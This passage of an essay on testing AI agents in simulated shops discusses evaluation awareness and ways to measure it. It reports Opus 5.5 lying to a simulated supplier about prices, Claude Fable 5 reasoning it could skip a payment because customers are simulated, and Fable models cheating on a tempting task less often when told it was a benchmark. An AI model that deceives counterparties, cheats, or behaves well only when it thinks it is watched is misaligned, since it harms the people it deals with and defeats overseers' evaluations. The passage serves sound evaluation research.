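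A new model also starts from a history it did not write. Had it run from the start, it might have checked with the operator days earlier and never reached this conversation. The history can also influence the new model, as it did in Choi and colleagues' model swaps. Those swaps were a form of replay on prepared tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* used another form, starting agents partway through earlier successful runs. A shop could use replay if its operator saved the full prompts, tool results, memory files and exact model version at each decision, since a transcript of the conversations alone may omit what the model saw.

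### When a model suspects a test

The main objection to all these simulations is that a model may behave differently when it thinks a setting is artificial. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this matters most for tests of conduct, where a model might behave well only because someone is watching. An agent that completes a task has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent in CRUX #1 that it was being evaluated, partly because they think hiding this from the best models is becoming hopeless.

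The argument is weaker for failures and rankings than for successes. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap, placed orders too small for the wholesale discount, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the model's low score of $9,628. If so, the score still understates what the model could do in a shop it believed was real. However, knowing how the demand formula works could have raised the score.

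An agent's conduct also affects its balance directly. Andon Labs describes a run in which Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda, told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and got the lower price. A real wholesaler might have asked for an invoice, and Opus might not have lied to a real wholesaler. Its balance therefore reflects both its skill at running a shop and its willingness to deceive simulated people.

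An agent that is aware of being tested can behave better or worse than it would in a real setting. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found evidence of the opposite effect using a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's cheating fell only from 57% to 53%.

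The same line therefore doubled the apparent difference between the two models, from 23 points to 46. This is an interaction between the model and the setting, so testing both models under identical conditions does not remove it. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line might also have worked as a hint to behave well, so a useful extra arm would mention good behaviour without mentioning a benchmark.

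It is easier to measure how often models suspect they are being tested than how that suspicion changes their behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

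Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on incidents in which a faulty setup connected models to real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulated, and the models discounted evidence that the systems were real.

Replays of real runs could make models less likely to suspect a test, because the emails, names and prices come from an actual business and contain fewer signs of one. Experimenters could also measure the effect of this awareness in a simulated shop by adding a line about a benchmark to a random half of the runs, and a line of the same length about something else to the rest. If the models' balances and treatment of suppliers are similar in both halves, awareness is less of a worry, though the line about a benchmark would make little difference to a model that had already recognised the simulation.
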